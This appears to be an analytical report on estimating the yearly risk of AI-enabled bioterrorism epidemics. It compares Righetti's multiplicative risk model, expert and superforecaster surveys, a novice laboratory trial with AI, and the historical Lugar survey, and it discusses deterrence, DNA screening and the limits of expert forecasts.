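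Righetti keeps O the same because he assumes that two effects roughly cancel out. AI improves people's plans, but the graduates who now get as far as making a virus are less able on average than the few who could do it before. The expected number of attacks is 0.056 per year, which gives a yearly epidemic risk of about 1.1%. His simulations give 1.05%, with an interval from 0.15% to almost 13%, and 14,000 expected deaths per year. If AI could also identify more dangerous viruses, the risk would rise only to 1.3%, but expected deaths would reach 52,000.

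Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the model. Their median estimates were lower, at 0.1% per year before AI (interval 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1% to 3.3%). One reason was that the median expert expected AI to raise the number of capable people to 350,000, compared with 981,000 in Righetti's simulations.

AI also changes who the likely attackers are. In the model, people with doctorates account for three quarters of the risk before AI and about a fifth with AI. A deterrent that works mainly on people with careers to protect would therefore lose much of its value. If it halved the intent rate among people with doctorates and had no effect on anyone else, it would cut total risk by 38% before AI but by only 10% with AI.

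### Where the intent rate comes from

Righetti expects the intent rate to be harder to pin down than the other parameters. He compared several ways of estimating it.

| Method | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Past plots whose authors might have used an epidemic virus if they could | About 0.01, for science and engineering graduates |
| Other rare violence, mainly plots to kill American presidents | About 0.1 |
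| Number of people with relevant extreme beliefs, times the share who act violently on such beliefs | At least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of experts and superforecasters | At most 0.01 to 100 for graduates, and 1 to 100 for people with laboratory doctorates |

The estimates range from 0.00002 to 100, a factor of five million. Righetti gave the survey less weight because some answers were so high that those respondents had probably misread the question. His figure for graduates, 0.03, is about the geometric mean of the first two rows. At that rate, such attempts would be roughly 2,000 times rarer than homicides in the United States.

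The first row is based on about two cases in 30 years, so one more or one fewer would change it by half. The second depends heavily on who counts as a potential attacker. Righetti divides 32 known plots against presidents by 400 million person-years, but Americans have lived almost 20 billion person-years since 1945, so he apparently has a much smaller group in mind. Dividing by the total for all Americans would give about 0.002 plots per million person-years, about fifty times lower.

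Public records probably miss many attempts. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some of the experts Righetti consulted felt strongly that more than ten people per year intend to use it. Applying his intent rates to everyone in the three groups, including those who would fail, gives about 2.6 attempts per year worldwide, or almost 80 in 30 years. The University of Maryland's database contains only 13 cases of individuals pursuing a biological agent of any kind between 1993 and 2024, so either many attempts go unrecorded or the rates are too high.

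#### Arguments for a low rate and a high one

One reason to expect a low rate is that most terrorists prefer limited killing and simple methods. According to the sceptical article in CTC Sentinel, they have favoured technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and an engineered virus is currently none of these. AI could weaken this argument by making such a virus cheap and accessible, although the virus might still be unreliable.

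Organised groups have also avoided contagious weapons and untried methods. Al-Qaida and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. Al-Qaida's leaders were at first sceptical of the September 11 plan because of its scale and complexity, but they went ahead with it. An organisation's initial reluctance is therefore only limited reassurance.

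The arguments for a higher rate mostly concern individuals. Someone acting alone has fewer allies to protect from infection, and the novelty of an engineered epidemic might attract a person who wants attention. Interest could also come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five per year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and there is some evidence that news coverage of public shootings leads to imitation. An average over quiet decades could therefore badly underestimate the rate after a first, widely reported attack. However, Covid-19 showed very prominently what a virus can do, and it doesn't seem to have made al-Qaida or the Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

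#### Why the rate doubles with AI

Righetti reasons that more people would try if AI raised their chance of success and cut the time needed (p and c in the deterrence formula). He therefore doubles the intent rate for everyone except people with laboratory doctorates, whose ability AI improves much less.

The direction is plausible, but the factor of two is a judgement with no data behind it, and the risk estimate depends heavily on it. Without the doubling, the yearly risk in the AI scenario would be about 0.7% rather than 1.1%. If graduates' intent rate instead rose elevenfold, in line with their ability to make the virus, the risk would be about 4%.

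Righetti and Amodei also disagree about whether experts or novices are more likely to want to attack. Righetti gives people with laboratory doctorates ten times the intent rate of graduates, reasoning that they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. Amodei thinks people with that much training usually have too much to lose. Both could be partly right. A chatbot can give novices awareness and confidence, so AI could remove the reasons for experts' higher rate, while novices would still have less to lose. If all three groups had the same intent rate, AI would multiply the risk by about twelve instead of seven.

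### How much deterrence could change

Because the model multiplies its terms, halving everyone's intent rate halves the yearly risk, from 0.15% to 0.08% before AI and from 1.1% to 0.6% with it. Governments would have to cut the intent rate by about 86% to bring the risk with AI back to its pre-AI level through deterrence alone.

Threats of punishment can reduce the intent rate only by deterring people who fear punishment. Suppose that 30% of would-be attackers do, and that a new threat stops half of them. The intent rate then falls by 15%, which lowers the yearly risk from 1.1% to just under 1%. Even a threat that stopped everyone who fears punishment would leave 70% of the risk. These percentages are invented, and none of the methods used to estimate the intent rate measures how many would-be attackers a threat would stop.

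The historical cases also come from a world in which attackers faced prison or death, so the intent rate based on them already reflects the effect of those threats. New threats of punishment might therefore achieve little, while anything that weakened the existing ones, such as a reliable way to stay anonymous, could raise the rate.

Halving L or O has the same effect as halving R. If safeguards on AI models halved the share of people who could make a virus, screening of DNA orders halved the share who could get the materials, and deterrence halved the intent rate, the risk would fall to an eighth, roughly its level before AI.

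### Surveys of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the largest survey of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change their estimates.

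In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the risk at 0.3% per year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Righetti reports that the median expert thought only about 10% of science and engineering graduates could obtain the genetic material for a particular dangerous virus, even if DNA suppliers had no legal duty to screen orders. But a large cluster of experts gave much higher figures, some citing private tests of the screening. Forecasts also depended noticeably on whether screening was compulsory.

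Parry and colleagues then asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models. Most expected AI to help far more than it did.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions, even though they knew the most about the work. This may be partly chance because the groups were small, but it is a reason not to assume that technical experts can accurately predict what novices can do. They may be even less reliable about what novices would want to do, which is outside their field.

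After seeing the trial's results, the 65 people who answered a second survey gave a median probability of 0.2% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, down from 0.3%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The change was small even though the results had surprised most of them, perhaps because they thought the risk depended mainly on other things. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which half of the novices with AI succeeded, the median rose to 1.3%.

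These figures answer a different question from Righetti's, although they look similar. In the follow-up, "human-caused" includes attacks by states and organised groups, as well as laboratory accidents, which no threat against terrorists would prevent. Someone could put the risk at 0.3% and believe that nearly all of it came from accidents.

### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues use a shorter model, in which expected harm equals the attempt rate times the success rate times severity. They examine three ways that wars that don't directly involve two great powers, such as civil wars, could affect catastrophic terrorism as AI improves.

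| Route | Attempts | Success | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters bring skills from war zones | Increase unlikely | Increase likely | Increase a realistic possibility |
| AI helps plan attacks | Increase likely | Increase likely | Increase a realistic possibility |
| AI helps groups coordinate | Increase a realistic possibility | Increase a realistic possibility | Increase a realistic possibility |

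They have moderate confidence in the first two routes and the least in the third, because no group is known to have used AI to coordinate in ways it previously couldn't. They judge only whether each quantity would increase, not by how much, and they assume that armed groups will get access to sufficiently capable AI.

The experts' attempt rate combines the number of people capable of an attack with how likely those people are to try, which Righetti keeps separate. The experts expect AI-assisted planning to produce more attempts mainly because it would make more people capable, so their forecast does not by itself imply that deterrence will weaken.

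*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, examines which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. One co-author, Juelich, interviewed former members of Boko Haram. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Specific predictions are easier to hold people to than vague warnings, but these can't be fully checked until an attack has happened. They also differ from an intent rate, since an account of how an attack would happen could be accurate without showing how likely the attack is.

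### How an earlier survey turned out

In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire on unconventional weapons to 132 security experts. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports the answers of the 85 who replied, among them former defence officials and a former director of the CIA.

| Type of attack | Median risk over 5 years | Average over 5 years | Median risk over 10 years | Average over 10 years |
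|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16% | 20% | 29% |
| Major biological | 10% | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Major chemical | 15% | 20% | 15% | 31% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 25% | 27% | 40% | 40% |

Lugar concluded that the combined risk of such an attack was "as high as 50%" over five years and 70% over ten. The experts did not give these combined figures, which are close to the results of treating the four median risks as independent (for five years, 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 48%). Lugar warned that the risks were not independent. If the same circumstances would produce several kinds of attack at once, the combined five-year risk could be as low as 25%, the largest single median.

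*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of the attacks had happened by 2024. This doesn't prove the experts wrong. In December 2009, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to hold up, but a forecast of even odds is compatible with no attack. The longer record is more informative. If the ten-year risk had been 70% and had continued at the same rate, the chance of 19 years without an attack would have been about 10%. With a ten-year risk of 40%, it would have been 38%. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but it is hard to say by how much.

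A commission appointed by the US Congress made a similar forecast in December 2008. It said terrorists were likely to carry out a biological or nuclear attack somewhere in the world within five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. No nuclear attack or major biological attack followed.

Some answers to Lugar's survey were hard to make sense of. The median risk of a chemical attack was 15% over both five years and ten, as if the second five years added no risk. Three people put the ten-year chemical risk at zero, and three put it at 100%. More than 30% of respondents put the ten-year risk of a dirty bomb between 50% and 60%, and some of them may have meant only that they didn't know. Lugar never defined "numerous fatalities", so two experts with the same expectations could have given different answers.

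Lugar said that his survey wasn't a scientific poll and that he hoped it would increase support for controlling these weapons. Booker and colleagues found that most later documents ignored his caution. An appendix by the same researchers, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), lists examples, including a 2005 headline that gave a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act within a decade, though the figure was for all four kinds of attack together. Righetti's report also describes the five-year figure of 50% as the experts' own estimate.

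### Why agreement is weak evidence

Righetti, his reviewers and the larger survey all put the yearly risk before AI between 0.1% and 0.3%, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Righetti used answers from the larger survey as one of his inputs, and recruited his five superforecasters from among those who had given high-quality responses to it. The reviewers read a draft with his estimates and reasoning before giving their own. Additional opinions help less when they share the same errors. If the errors of any two reviewers had a correlation of 0.8, the average of all eleven estimates would be about as reliable as 1.2 independent estimates.

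A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, the median risk was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200, from 0.005% to 1%. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, after respondents had seen the trial results and each other's forecasts. The trial measured laboratory skill, so it gave them no new evidence about how many people want to start an epidemic.

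Experts may also share a bias. Baxter and colleagues quote a 2005 Wall Street Journal article in which Carl Bialik argued that weapons experts naturally tend to overstate risk because greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. Researchers who study AI risks could have the same bias. People who work for AI companies might have reasons to either overstate or understate the risks.

Above all, forecasters get almost no feedback on events this rare. Someone who predicts rain every day soon learns whether their 30% forecasts come true about 30% of the time. But if the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.15%, there is a 97% chance of seeing none in 20 years. If the risk were ten times lower, that chance would be 99.7%, so forecasters could hardly distinguish the two rates after two decades. Even at the higher rate, it would take about 460 years to have a 50% chance of seeing at least one epidemic.

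The lack of past attacks doesn't prove the sceptics right either. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They argue that many risks from advanced AI have not occurred to analysts, so nobody has assigned them a probability. A model of one type of attack can't include these risks, however carefully experts estimate its terms.

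Police and intelligence agencies know about plots that never became public, and Righetti thinks this gives governments more ways to reduce the uncertainty about the intent rate. Even a confidential count of people who worked on such a plot for a month or more would be better evidence than two historical cases. If agencies also recorded why these people stopped, the data could help separate those who feared punishment from those who found the work too hard.
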